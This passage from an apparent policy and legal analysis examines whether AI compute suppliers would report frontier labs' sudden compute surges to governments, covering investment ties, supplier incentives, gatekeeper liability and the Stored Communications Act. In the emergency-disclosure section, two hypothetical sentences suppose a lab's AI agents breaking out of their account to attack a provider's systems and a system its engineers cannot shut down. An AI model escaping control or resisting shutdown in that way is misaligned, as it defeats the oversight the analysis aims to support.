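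Microsoft's rights to this research would end early if OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A panel of independent experts had to verify any claim by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. The two companies had therefore agreed, for commercial reasons, on a way to check for a major advance in AI, but the announced terms did not require the panel to report its findings to a government.

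The companies have since revised the contract, and the panel's role may have changed. Malik (2026), in *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset*, reports that Microsoft no longer has exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products. Microsoft remains OpenAI's main cloud provider, according to the website index.vn, but OpenAI can now offer all its products through other clouds.

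Amazon is the other large cloud provider that owns part of OpenAI. It has completed a $50 billion investment for a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the *Financial Times*. OpenAI has expanded its $38 billion contract with Amazon's cloud division by $100 billion, to be spent over eight years.

Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in 2026. This replaced a September 2025 plan to invest up to $100 billion in steps, as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems into service. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in late 2025 that Nvidia had discussed guaranteeing some of OpenAI's loans for data centres, which would require Nvidia to pay the lenders if OpenAI couldn't.

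Under AMD's deal with OpenAI, the client can become a shareholder in the supplier, rather than the reverse. In October 2025, AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first batch when it deploys a gigawatt of AMD's chips. It earns the rest as its purchases grow to six gigawatts, provided AMD's share price also reaches certain targets.

Chip suppliers usually don't know what happens to their products after delivery. The warrants give AMD a reason to keep track for longer, because it has to know when OpenAI reaches each stage of the deployment. AMD would learn how much hardware OpenAI had bought and switched on, but not what the hardware was running.

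Oracle is mainly a seller to OpenAI and is not known to own shares in it. Press reports in September 2025 put their contract at about $300 billion over roughly five years. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres, so it needs OpenAI to keep paying.

The table lists the main ties. Most figures for Anthropic come from its final prospectus, as reported by Lichtenberg and Cape Fear Advisors. "None known" means only that no such tie is public.

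| Lab and supplier | Shares | Compute or chips | Loans and guarantees | Competing AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Amazon | 14.6%, worth $161 billion at listing | At least $110.0 billion to April 2036 | Convertible notes; up to $15 billion more at compute milestones | Nova; stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic: Google | 13.4%, worth $147 billion at listing | At least $121.3 billion to July 2033 | Up to $20 billion, less up to $10 billion after its share purchase | Gemini |
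| Anthropic: Microsoft | $1 billion bought at listing, plus earlier investment | At least $47.2 billion to June 2033 | None known | Its own models; stake in OpenAI |
| Anthropic: Broadcom | $1 billion bought at listing | Chip lease of $125.2 billion over five years | Up to $42 billion of rent notes; $29 billion guarantee | None known |
| Anthropic: SpaceXAI | None known | Up to $120.5 billion through 2029; either side can end it early | None known | Grok |
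| Anthropic: Nvidia | $10 billion bought at listing, 0.9% | Chips, mostly through cloud providers | None known | Open models; stake in OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Microsoft | About 27% in October 2025 | $24.1 billion of revenue in the year to June 2026 | $6.0 billion of unpaid bills in June 2026 | Its own models; stake in Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Amazon | About 5%, bought for $50 billion | $138 billion in contracts | None known | Nova; stake in Anthropic |
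| OpenAI: Nvidia | $30 billion invested | Chips, mostly through cloud providers | Reported talks about guarantees | Open models; stake in Anthropic |
| OpenAI: AMD | OpenAI can buy up to 160 million AMD shares | Up to six gigawatts of chips | None known | Stake in Anthropic |
| OpenAI: Oracle | None known | About $300 billion over five years, as reported in 2025 | None known | None known |

### What the Federal Trade Commission found

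The best official evidence on what these partners learn comes from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. In January 2024, it ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), OpenAI and Anthropic to hand over information about their partnerships. Its staff report, published a year later (FTC, 2025), covered Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's separate partnerships with Anthropic.

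FTC staff found that these partnerships gave cloud providers access to sensitive technical and business information that other companies couldn't get. Providers had also gained certain rights to be consulted or to exercise control, and some labs had to spend much of the money invested in them on their investor's cloud. The FTC worried about competition because a partner could use what it learned to improve its own products. Lina Khan, who opened the inquiry as the agency's chair, told Axios in the week of Anthropic's listing that the stakes create "the deep kind of conflicts" that had worried regulators.

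This finding matters for early warning because it suggests that a partner could know more about a lab's plans than it could learn from usage records. The finding is only a rough guide to what partners know today, because all three partnerships have signed new terms since the study. The information may also be split between teams inside the supplier. An investment team might know the lab's revenue forecast while the cloud division knows its chip orders, and a company that wants to keep its clients' trust has good reason to stop those teams from sharing what they know.

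### Labs that supply themselves

Google DeepMind, Meta's AI lab and SpaceXAI get much or all of their compute from their own corporate groups, so there may be no contract setting out expected demand and no bill showing a change in it. Outside cloud providers cannot report such a lab's use of its parent's chips.

Outside companies can still learn about new construction. Nvidia knows roughly how many chips it sells to Meta and SpaceX. Broadcom helps design Google's AI chips and TSMC manufactures them, so both would notice if Google ordered far more. Power companies would hear about a new site early because the site needs a grid connection. Meta also rents some capacity from CoreWeave and other clouds, which could see that part of its demand.

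Suppliers would not necessarily notice if a company moved chips it already had from other work to AI research. Google uses its chips for search, advertising, YouTube and outside cloud clients as well as for research. If it gave DeepMind twice as many by taking them from other divisions, it would not need to order more, and its total power use might barely change. An independent lab can also move chips from serving customers to research, but it has no search engine or advertising business to take them from.

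SpaceXAI could expand its research quickly by ending its contracts with Anthropic. It can give notice from January 2027, and by the end of May it could have back capacity for which Anthropic had been paying about $3.1 billion a month. It could use all of those chips for its own research without buying more. Anthropic, by then a former client as well as a direct competitor, would have the best evidence of any outsider of a possible surge at SpaceXAI, because it would know exactly how much capacity it had lost.

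## What a supplier gains and loses by reporting a client

Some suppliers could gain a lot by reporting a client's unusual demand to the government, but suppliers also have reasons to keep quiet. The client is paying them to meet that demand, a report might do them serious harm, nobody is likely to punish them for saying nothing, and the evidence is usually ambiguous. If all of this holds, a self-interested supplier will report only if it expects to gain more than it loses.

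### The argument for silence

Suppliers profit when a lab's demand grows, and a chip supplier that invests in its customers can profit twice. *Nvidia's $100 billion OpenAI investment raises eyebrows and a key question* (Kahn, 2025) cites an estimate by NewStreet Research that for every $10 billion Nvidia invests in OpenAI, Nvidia gets back $35 billion in chip purchases or lease payments. Nvidia had also signed a $6.3 billion deal to buy any cloud capacity that CoreWeave couldn't sell. CoreWeave supplies OpenAI, so if a government made OpenAI slow down, Nvidia could lose chip sales and also have to pay CoreWeave for the unused capacity.

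A large supplier has more at stake than the lab's orders, however. Amazon runs a retail business, Google sells advertising, and both rent computing to companies throughout the economy. If a lab lost control of a dangerous AI system, or someone stole it, the damage could reach all of those businesses. A supplier also has less money to lose when chips are scarce, because it can replace the client with a waiting buyer and lose only the difference between their prices, plus the cost of the changeover.

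A supplier could lose business if a client learned that it had been reported. *The New Gatekeepers*, a law review article about companies that police other companies, describes an auditor that US regulators required Facebook to hire. The auditor's main sanction was to refuse to approve Facebook's reports, and Facebook could respond by hiring a different auditor. An AI lab could likewise give its next contract to another cloud provider. The supplier's other clients might also wonder what it was telling officials about them. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight through US compute providers could affect the providers' sales abroad, including to foreign governments.

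But a lab can't leave a major supplier as easily as Facebook could change auditors. It may owe minimum payments for years, and when chips are scarce it may not find another supplier. According to *The New Gatekeepers*, companies that control access to an important market are stronger enforcers because losing their business can be devastating. Compute suppliers fall between those companies and auditors. The lab pays them, as Facebook paid its auditor, but it can't work without them.

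A report might also earn the supplier some goodwill from the government. Some cloud providers hold classified government data, so the government is another client whose trust they need. But officials who want their country's labs to pull ahead might regard a warning as a nuisance.

Suppliers that don't report a client seem unlikely to be held liable, judging by how the law treats others who fail to stop a client's misconduct. *Compliance Gatekeepers* (2024), a study of the outside experts companies hire to help them obey the law, argues that these experts should face "a meaningful threat of liability". One obstacle is *in pari delicto* ("in equal fault"), a doctrine that can prevent a company that did wrong from suing its advisers for negligence. A compute supplier with no duty to report would be even less likely to be held liable than these experts.

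After a disaster, investigators would ask who had known about the client's demand, and the supplier's invoices would show what it had sold and when. The supplier could lose contracts and face new regulation because of public anger, even if no court found it liable. Fear of this is probably the best reason for a cautious company to report a client, although the blame is distant and uncertain, while the client's anger would be immediate.

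A supplier could also cite ambiguity as an excuse for not reporting a client. In the example of an agency that reviews labs' demand every quarter, only 7.5% of flags were correct, and no manager wants to accuse a major client on those odds. But a supplier could simply tell an agency that a client had doubled its order in eight weeks and let the agency find out why. It would need to be sure only of its own figures, which makes ambiguity a weaker reason for silence, provided that officials don't treat every report as an allegation.

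### When reporting would pay

These gains and losses fit into one inequality. A supplier that considers only its own interests reports if

p × r × D + G > K

Here *p* is the chance that the demand points to real danger, *r* is the share of the resulting harm that a report would prevent, and *D* is what the supplier would lose from that harm. *G* is the value of side benefits, such as goodwill, avoided blame or a setback for a competitor. *K* is the cost of reporting, including lost business and any fall in the value of the supplier's shares in the lab. *G* and *K* are probability-weighted averages, so a 20% chance of losing $5 billion counts as a $1 billion loss.

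Suppose a surge has a 7.5% chance of reflecting real acceleration, and a quarter of such accelerations would end in serious harm, so *p* is about 2%. Suppose also that a report would avert only 10% of the harm, because the agency might not act or might act too late. The table applies these invented figures to three kinds of supplier.

| Supplier | D | p × r × D | G | K | Does it report? | Lowest p at which it would |
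|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholder | $300 billion | $0.6 billion | $0.2 billion | $3.0 billion | No | 9.3% |
| Plain seller | $50 billion | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion | $1.0 billion | No | 18% |
| Competitor | $300 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.2 billion | $1.0 billion | Yes | 0% |

The shareholder owns a $100 billion stake in the lab and also sells it compute. It sees a 20% chance that a report would lead to restrictions that cut the value of its stake by 10%, an expected loss of $2 billion. It also expects that reporting would cost it $1 billion of business. The plain seller and the competitor risk only the business. The competitor also runs its own lab, and it sees a 10% chance that a report would slow its rival, which would be worth $12 billion to it.

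On these numbers, the shareholder would lose three times as much as the plain seller by reporting, yet it would report at about half the probability of danger that the plain seller would require, because it is a bigger company and has more to lose from a disaster. The competitor would report even if it knew the client was harmless, because the side benefits alone exceed what it would lose.

The last column is (K − G) / (r × D), which comes from rearranging the inequality. A supplier is therefore more likely to report if it expects the government to act on the report. If a report averted 30% of the harm instead of 10%, the shareholder's threshold would fall from 9.3% to 3.1%. Confidentiality could matter even more. If the agency could keep the report secret, reducing *K* to $0.5 billion, the threshold would fall to 1% and the shareholder would report.

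Fear of blame gives a supplier another reason to report, but it may not make reporting profitable. Suppose investigators had a 50% chance of discovering the supplier's silence after a disaster, and that discovery would cost the supplier $50 billion. With a 2% chance of disaster, avoiding that blame is worth $0.5 billion today. The shareholder's gain from reporting would rise from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion, well short of the $3 billion cost.

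*D* also leaves out most of the harm, since a company can't lose more than it is worth. If a disaster cost the world $10 trillion, the same report would be worth $20 billion on average to everyone combined, but the shareholder would count only its own $0.6 billion. *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability* (Kraakman, 1998) reviews a similar problem in accident law, where people who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful.

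The inequality assumes that one person makes all of a company's decisions. But the account manager who notices a surge could lose a bonus by raising it, and the board, which would worry about a disaster, may never hear of it. An employee might also report the client to the government even if the company would not.

### Waiting for another supplier to report

A large lab has several suppliers, and each may hope that another will take the risk of reporting. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) analyses this kind of situation as a game. Suppose *n* suppliers know of the danger. If at least one reports, every supplier gains *b*, and each one that reports loses *c*. In the terms used above, *b* is p × r × D and *c* is K − G. Because *b* is larger than *c*, any supplier would report if it were the only one, but each would rather another did.

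No choice is best regardless of what the others do. A supplier should report if the rest are going to stay silent, and stay silent if one of them is going to report. If the suppliers are all alike and can't coordinate, the only equilibrium in which they all behave the same way is one where each leaves the matter partly to chance. Let *s* be the probability that any one supplier stays silent. Reporting gives it b − c for certain. Staying silent gives it *b* unless the other n − 1 suppliers also stay silent, which happens with probability s^(n−1). In equilibrium the two options are equally good:

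b − c = b × (1 − s^(n−1)), so s = (c/b)^(1/(n−1))

The chance that all of them stay silent is s^n:

P(no report) = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If a supplier loses half as much by reporting as it gains, a lone supplier always reports. With two suppliers, the chance that neither reports is 25%. With five, each reports only about 16% of the time, so the chance that none does is 42%. That chance approaches 50% as the number of suppliers grows. Diekmann observes that the players gain nothing by counting on one another to report. On average, each ends up with the gain minus the loss (b − c), which it could have had for certain by reporting.

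Many suppliers don't face this dilemma. In the table, the shareholder and the plain seller wouldn't report even if they were the only ones who knew, so whether others also know doesn't affect their decision.

Laboratory experiments support only half of the theory. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, found that each person volunteered less often in larger groups, as predicted, but that it became rarer for nobody to volunteer. They attribute this to random variation in behavior, which makes a larger group more likely to include someone who volunteers for reasons the theory leaves out. *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) reports that experiments typically fail to find the predicted rise in total silence. It would be risky to count on the same result from companies, which might behave less randomly than people in a laboratory because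 lawyers would review the decision.

The formula also assumes that all suppliers face the same costs. *The emergence of conventions in the repeated volunteer's dilemma* (Przepiorka, Bouman and de Kwaadsteniet, 2021) describes how, when the same group plays many times, members with equal costs often take turns, but a member with a lower cost usually ends up volunteering alone. In one of the paper's own experiments, each of three players received 80 cents if anyone volunteered. Volunteering cost 50 cents, or 30 for a favoured player in some groups. In a second experiment, drawing attention to one player wasn't enough to make that player the sole volunteer without a real difference in cost.

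Suppliers are unlikely to take turns reporting, because surges that deserve a report are rare and the other suppliers wouldn't see a confidential report. Reporting would hurt some suppliers less than others, so the one with the least to lose would be the natural volunteer. Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) found in *Welfare in the volunteer's dilemma* that adding players doesn't always make success less likely when each player knows only what it would lose itself by volunteering. A larger group is more likely to include someone who would lose little.

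Reporting may also cost each supplier less when several do it, since a lab can't take its business away from all of them. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) models costs that fall steeply with each extra volunteer. If the benefit is 1 and a lone volunteer bears a cost of 0.5, two volunteers bear 0.25 each and three bear 0.125 each. The chance that no one reports is then about 11% with two suppliers and 20% with five, less than half the chance in Diekmann's version. If costs are low enough, a larger group is more likely to produce a report.

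The suppliers could solve the problem more directly by talking to each other and agreeing on who reports. Diekmann finds that the game has a definite answer only when the players can communicate freely. But competition and confidentiality duties may prevent the suppliers from talking. *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Weesie, 1994) suggests that if they could only watch each other, each would have to decide how long to wait for another to report. An eight-week surge might end before any supplier stopped waiting and reported it.

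One report may not be enough either, since an agency may need several suppliers' records to recognise a surge. The first supplier to report would then take the losses without knowing whether the others would provide the rest of the records.

### Reports from competitors

A supplier that competes with a lab will often have the least to lose from reporting it. The supplier could slow the lab down without lying, by describing a real but ordinary increase in demand in alarming terms and timing the report for the month before the lab launched a new model.

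Competitors also have reasons not to report a client. A government alarmed by one lab might regulate all labs, including the one that reported it. A cloud provider known for informing on rivals would find it harder to win other AI companies as clients.

A government has good reason to discount a warning from a supplier that competes with the client. Suppose AI is accelerating a client's research in 1% of cases. A supplier with no stake in the client beyond its sales reports 40% of those cases and 2% of ordinary ones, while a competitor reports 90% and 60%. A report from the first supplier raises the chance of real acceleration from 1% to about 17%, but a report from the competitor raises it to only 1.5%. A report from a supplier that owns a large share of the client could be the most convincing of all, because the supplier would be putting its own money at risk, but such reports would probably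 be rare.

*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) models a comparable problem in Britain's National Health Service. Managers must accept or reject a report without knowing whether the whistleblower is genuine or vexatious (out to cause trouble), and without directly seeing how serious the violation is. If they wrongly reject it, the truth may come out only years later, and they give less weight to distant consequences. An official who receives a competitor's report would face the same temptation to reject it, because acting on it could mean an immediate fight with a powerful lab, while the blame for ignoring it might fall on a successor.

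When a supplier competes with the lab it reports, officials can partly get around the problem of motive by asking for evidence. The supplier's motive doesn't change how many chips it delivered, and its invoices are much easier to check than its opinion of what the chips are for. Officials could compare the invoices with other suppliers' records and ask the lab to explain. These checks would also discourage reports made only to cause trouble, because a competitor gains nothing from a warning that officials dismiss.

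### Suppliers as gatekeepers

Lawmakers can change a supplier's incentives by making it liable for its client's misconduct. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, calls this gatekeeper liability. It applies to private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant who won't approve false accounts. A whistleblower, by contrast, can tell the authorities about misconduct but can't necessarily stop it. In this theory, a good gatekeeper can detect or prevent misconduct reliably and more cheaply than the state, and already has some reason of its own to do so.

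Compute suppliers meet these conditions only in part. They can easily monitor how much compute a lab demands but often can't tell what it's for, and their incentives are mixed. More fundamentally, a lab that triples its compute hasn't necessarily done anything wrong. Suppliers have no standard for judging how fast a lab may grow, whereas accountants can check a client's books against accounting rules.

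A supplier could refuse to deliver the extra chips instead of reporting the lab. Refusing would slow the lab at once, but the supplier would certainly lose the sale and might breach its contract. The lab could also buy from another supplier. The supplier would lose less by reporting, and a report could lead a government to act on the lab's whole supply, so reporting works better than refusal in a market with several suppliers.

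Having several gatekeepers can make each of them less effective. *Multiple Gatekeepers*, which examines the lawyers, banks and other advisers on a single corporate deal, argues that each adviser's ability to deter fraud can depend on the others, and that dividing the work leaves gaps. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Tuch, 2017) adds that gatekeepers may not suspect anything until they pool their information, and suggests encouraging them to work together. Compute suppliers serving the same client could face the same problems.

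Tuch also examines a proposal by the legal scholars Stavros Gadinis and Colby Mangels under which gatekeepers would only have to report suspicions to a regulator, and in return would be immune from lawsuits over what they reported. Requiring only suspicion makes it harder for a company to claim that it wasn't sure enough to act. Immunity would also lower *K* in the inequality, although an angry client could still take its business elsewhere.

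It is hard to decide how much the immunity should cover. Tuch argues that if it is narrow, reporting could make the gatekeeper's position worse by proving that it had noticed warning signs and should have investigated further. But a gatekeeper with broad immunity has little reason to keep looking once it has filed its report. A compute supplier could, for example, report a surge in its first week and ignore everything it learned over the next seven weeks.

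### From silence to concealment

Concealment is riskier than silence because it leaves traces, such as a relabelled account or an order split between two subsidiaries. A supplier would normally take that risk only if it expected someone to look for the demand. Suppose it would lose $10 billion if the government discovered the demand, and the chance of discovery is 30% if it stays silent. If concealment cut that chance to 10%, it would save the supplier $2 billion on average. But if there were also a 10% chance of someone exposing the cover-up, at a cost of $30 billion, concealment would add an expected loss of $3 billion, which is more than it saves. If the chance of exposure were 5%, the added loss would be only $1.5 billion, and the supplier would be better off on average concealing the demand.

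A supplier can also choose not to find out what a client is doing, which falls between staying silent and covering it up. It might stop recording how busy its chips are, delete its logs sooner, or let the client install software that hides the details. Each step could have an innocent purpose, such as protecting the client's privacy, and would be hard to prosecute. It becomes concealment when the supplier does it to hide the client's demand from others.

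Badly designed liability can encourage a supplier to avoid looking for signs of danger. Kraakman's 1998 review describes research on companies that are liable for their employees' misconduct. Closer monitoring helps such a company prevent wrongdoing, but it also produces evidence that outsiders can use against the company, so the company may monitor too little or not at all. If a court can hold the company liable only after finding that an employee was negligent, the company also has a reason to withhold what it knows. A compute supplier that faced penalties for ignoring signs of danger could likewise monitor its clients less.

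Kraakman discusses a remedy that makes a company liable only if it fails to take reasonable steps to monitor. Under such a rule, a compute supplier could face penalties for keeping inadequate records rather than for what the records show. Heim and colleagues treat record keeping as separate from reporting, and suggest that in many cases providers should hold the information until a government asks for it under existing legal powers. Once the government asks, the supplier must either answer or refuse, and a false answer would be concealment.

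A company that supplies its own lab could conceal unusual demand most easily, because it has no outside client whose invoices and payments must match its records.

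## Confidentiality: contracts, trade secrets and the Stored Communications Act

A supplier that decided a report was worthwhile would still have to ask its lawyers whether it was legal. Its contract with the lab probably forbids it to share the lab's business information, and trade secret law protects some of the same information. Cloud providers must also comply with the Stored Communications Act, a 1986 US law that limits what online service providers may tell the government about their customers.

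### What customer agreements protect

In its published agreement for ordinary customers, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, promises not to "disclose Your Content to any government or third party" unless it has to comply with the law or a binding order. That promise doesn't cover the number of chips a lab has reserved. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms of service, notes that account information comes under AWS's privacy notice instead.

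AWS's *Privacy Notice* (2020) does little to protect a lab's usage records, because it covers personal information and a count of reserved chips isn't information about a person. The notice also lets AWS release account information when it believes this is appropriate to protect the security of AWS, its customers or others. Under these standard terms, Amazon promises least about the records that are most useful for early warning.

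Microsoft and Google offer broader protection. Microsoft's standard customer agreement covers any non-public information that a reasonable person would understand to be confidential, including the terms of the agreement. Google Cloud's terms cover information that one side discloses to the other and that would normally count as confidential. A lab that told its Google account manager about next year's training plans could expect Google to keep them private. It would have a weaker claim over figures that Google measures, such as how busy the chips are, because the lab never disclosed them.

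All these companies reserve the right to disclose what the law requires. Anyscale, which sells a platform for running AI workloads, uses typical wording. Its terms allow disclosure that a court, an administrative agency or another governmental body requires, according to ConductAtlas' *AWS notice of legal requirement to disclose*. This exception doesn't cover a report that a supplier volunteers.

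Suppliers usually promise to warn the client when a government asks for its data. An older AWS agreement commits the company to notify the client of any legal demand for its content, unless notice would be illegal. Google promises reasonable efforts to notify the client before disclosing data and to follow its reasonable requests about opposing the demand. ConductAtlas lists a comparable clause for 267 of the 343 platforms it tracks. A lab could therefore learn that an agency was investigating a surge in its demand before the agency received any records, unless a court had ordered the supplier not to tell the lab.

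Frontier labs are unlikely to sign these published terms unchanged. Lawyers on both sides negotiate contracts worth tens of billions of dollars, and the confidentiality clauses most likely cover capacity, prices and delivery dates, since a competitor could use all of these. The contracts that matter most may therefore not have the gaps found in the published terms. A lab could instead give its supplier permission in advance to report certain changes in demand.

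### What a breach would cost

A lab that discovered a breach could ask a court to forbid further disclosures and could sue for its losses. The standard AWS agreement caps AWS's liability at what the customer paid for the relevant services over the previous 12 months. Such a cap would be about $11 billion for Anthropic, based on its average minimum payment to Amazon, though the two companies may have agreed on a different one.

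The lab might struggle to prove that the report had caused it a loss. If an agency received the report in confidence and took no action, the lab would have little loss to show. If the agency did restrict the lab, the supplier could argue that a lawful government decision had caused the loss.

The supplier would face a greater risk if the lab could use the breach to leave the contract, which Anthropic's contracts with the hyperscalers allow only after a serious, unrepaired breach. A lab that wanted to escape its minimum commitment could argue that this breach can't be repaired, because the supplier can't take back what it has told a government. Amazon might then have to defend its claim to most of $110 billion in promised payments because of a one-page report. A lab is unlikely to want to leave while it is short of chips, but it might if its growth had stalled.

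US courts sometimes refuse to enforce a promise of secrecy that would hide wrongdoing. In *Lachman v. Sperry-Sun* (1972), the owners of an oil well had hired a company to survey it and keep the results confidential. The survey showed that the well ran under a neighbour's land, and the surveyors told the neighbour. When the owners sued for breach of contract, a federal appeals court sided with the surveyors because public policy favours exposing that kind of wrong. A compute supplier that found evidence of theft or fraud could make the same defence, but this would be much harder for a supplier that had only noticed a client growing very fast.

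### Trade secrets

Information is a trade secret under US law if it has economic value because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A lab's compute plans could qualify, because they could help others guess the size and date of its next model. Anthropic's warning to investors that its suppliers might use knowledge of such plans against it would help show that the plans have value. A company that reveals a trade secret it had a duty to keep can face an injunction and damages, which may reach three times the loss if it acted wilfully and maliciously.

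In 2016, Congress gave some people immunity from trade secret claims when they disclose secrets in confidence to an attorney or to a federal, state or local official. The immunity, set out in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers disclosures made "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". According to the law firm Troutman, the drafters wanted to stop employers from bullying whistleblowers by threatening to sue.

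Because of that purpose, the immunity would give a supplier little protection. It covers an "individual", which in US statutes normally means a human being, not a corporation. An account manager at Amazon could rely on it, but Amazon probably could not.

The person must also suspect a violation of law, though not necessarily a crime, and tripling a company's compute isn't a violation. But if a listed lab had told investors that its new chips were serving customers, and the supplier's records showed that they weren't, an employee could suspect the lab of misleading investors and report that. The lab might reply that the employee's real aim was to raise an alarm about AI, in which case the report was not "solely" about the suspected violation.

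Even an employee who met every condition would be protected only from trade secret claims. Wallerstein and Stabile, in *Navigating whistleblower immunity for trade secret misappropriation*, report that the immunity has recently been read to cover claims under state as well as federal trade secret law. Its text doesn't cover breach of contract claims and creates no exception to the Stored Communications Act.

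### What suppliers learn as investors

Investors in a private company commonly negotiate for regular financial reports. In return, they promise to keep the information confidential unless the law requires disclosure, and to use it only for managing their investment. A hyperscaler that learned of a lab's plans through such a report would break the investment agreement by volunteering them to an agency, even if its cloud contract allowed it.

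These information rights typically end when the company goes public. Anthropic's listing in November 2026 may therefore have ended some of its suppliers' rights, though probably not their duty to protect information they had already received. Amazon's and Google's financing and compute contracts with Anthropic have their own confidentiality terms.

Once a lab is publicly traded, a supplier that knows of an unannounced surge in the lab's demand has to be careful about trading the lab's shares or tipping off anyone who might. But insider trading law would rarely prevent the supplier from telling an official in confidence.

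### The Stored Communications Act

Congress passed the Stored Communications Act in 1986 to protect the privacy of data people had begun to leave with online services. Pell and Salgado (2024), in *Privacy Protections of the Stored Communications Act Gutted by California Court*, explain that lawmakers feared weak protection would erode privacy and discourage customers from using new technology. The Act still divides providers into its two original categories. An *electronic communication service* lets people send and receive messages, while a *remote computing service* provides computer storage or processing to the public over a network.

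A cloud that rents out AI chips fits the Act's definition of a remote computing service well, even though the remote computers of 1986 were mostly mainframes that processed other companies' paperwork. In *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, Pfefferkorn argues that companies hosting chatbots provide remote computing services, electronic communication services, or both. Pfefferkorn cites a warrant application for OpenAI's records that relied on the Act as evidence that the government agrees, but acknowledges that the agent may have copied the wording from a template.

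If that is right, the labs are bound too. A lab that wanted to show an agency that its customers had caused its surge in demand could share its own totals, but it would need those customers' consent, or another exception, to name them.

The Act treats content and customer records differently. A provider may not disclose content to anyone unless a listed exception applies. For records, section 2702(a)(3), as reproduced on FindLaw, bars a provider that serves the public from knowingly divulging "a record or other information pertaining to" a customer to any governmental entity. Pell and Salgado divide these records into basic details that identify the customer, such as a name or card number, and everything else, which most people call metadata.

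A customer can sue a provider that knowingly violates the Act. Under the U.S. Code (2010), the customer can recover its actual losses and any profit the provider made from the violation, with a minimum of $1,000, and a court can add punitive damages if the violation was wilful. Improperly disclosing records is not a crime under the Act. The damages might be small compared with the value of the contract, but few company lawyers would approve a report that a federal statute appears to forbid.

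The US Constitution is less of an obstacle to disclosing this kind of information. Under the third-party doctrine, people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they give to a business. Lu argues that the doctrine may leave compute usage figures unprotected, though not encrypted content. If a supplier is willing to disclose a lab's usage records, the lab's protection therefore comes mainly from the statute, which Congress could change.

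### When a provider may disclose customer records

The Stored Communications Act lets a provider hand over records in response to legal process, such as a subpoena or a court order. This is of limited use for early warning because the government must already know enough to request the records.

Consent is the simplest way round the ban. A lab could agree in its cloud contract that the provider may tell a named agency whenever reserved capacity grows by more than an agreed amount. Getting the lab to agree is difficult, as is stopping it from withdrawing consent when its demand surges. A general clause buried in standard terms might not be enough. Lu argues that consent to searches under the Fourth Amendment depends on how specific and clear the terms are, and a court could well apply the same test to consent under the Act.

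A provider may also disclose records where this is necessarily incident to running the service or to protecting its "rights or property". This exception suits a provider dealing with fraud or an intrusion. If a lab's AI agents broke out of their account and began attacking the provider's systems, the provider could probably send the relevant records to the authorities. The exception probably doesn't cover a client that only orders more chips and pays its bills on time, because that doesn't threaten anyone's property.

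Providers can also disclose records in an emergency, if they believe in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A doubled chip order with several innocent explanations would be a poor basis for that belief. An earlier example put the chance that a flagged surge would end in serious harm at about 2%. The Act sets no minimum probability, and a 2% chance of a catastrophe is worth worrying about, but the provider has to believe that there is an emergency now and that disclosure can't wait.

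The case would be stronger if the provider knew something more specific, for example if the lab's engineers told the provider's support staff that they had lost control of a system and couldn't shut it down, and asked for help isolating it. The provider could then reasonably fear for people's safety and share the usage records that showed where the system was running, but the report would no longer be an early warning.

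Because the test is good faith, a provider that sincerely believed in the danger might be protected even if it proved wrong. It would have to persuade a court that it was sincere, which would be harder for a provider that also competed with the lab. The Justice Department must tell Congress each year how many accounts were the subject of emergency disclosures it received, but it doesn't have to say whose they were.

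The Stored Communications Act lets a provider give a client's files to law enforcement if it came across them by accident and they appear to concern a crime. The Act has no equivalent exception for records, so a cloud provider could give law enforcement the client's billing data only if another exception applied.

### Why a provider can tell almost anyone except the government

The Stored Communications Act's ban on disclosing customer records covers only disclosure to governmental entities. Another clause expressly permits disclosure to "any person other than a governmental entity". The Act therefore bars Amazon from describing a lab's chip orders to the Commerce Department, but not to a newspaper, a research institute or a rival lab.

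In the Stored Communications Act, Congress restricted government access to customer records more tightly than private access because a government can use the records to investigate and punish people. Banning all disclosure would have been unworkable, since companies pass customer records to banks, auditors and debt collectors every day. The result is still perverse for AI early warning, because the Act allows disclosure to a competitor but forbids it to the government, the only body that could respond.

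The Stored Communications Act defines a "governmental entity" as a department or agency of the United States, a state or a state's subdivision, and does not mention foreign governments. On a literal reading, a US cloud provider could volunteer a lab's usage records to the UK's AI Security Institute but not to its American counterpart. A cautious lawyer might hesitate, because the Act has a separate exception for certain orders from foreign governments, which would be largely unnecessary for records if providers could already disclose them freely.

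Suppliers could try to use the gap by reporting to a private clearing house, which would combine their records and alert the government to anything alarming. The combined records could also show the whole surge, which no single supplier sees. But if a government agency had set up or directed the clearing house, a court might treat a report to it as a report to the agency. The lab's confidentiality clause would also apply, since such clauses normally cover disclosure to private recipients as well as to the government.

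A provider could also report totals that don't identify anyone. The number of AI chips in use across a region, totaled over hundreds of clients, probably doesn't pertain to any one customer. Anonymity is harder to keep for the largest orders. If a provider told an agency that an unnamed AI company had just reserved another 120,000 chips, officials could guess the name because so few companies place orders that large.

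### Which suppliers the Act covers

The hypothetical lab that tripled its capacity in eight weeks had four suppliers, and the Act would treat them differently. Information about the lab's reserved capacity is almost certainly a customer record, or at least "other information" about a customer. It is harder to tell whether each supplier provides storage or processing "to the public".

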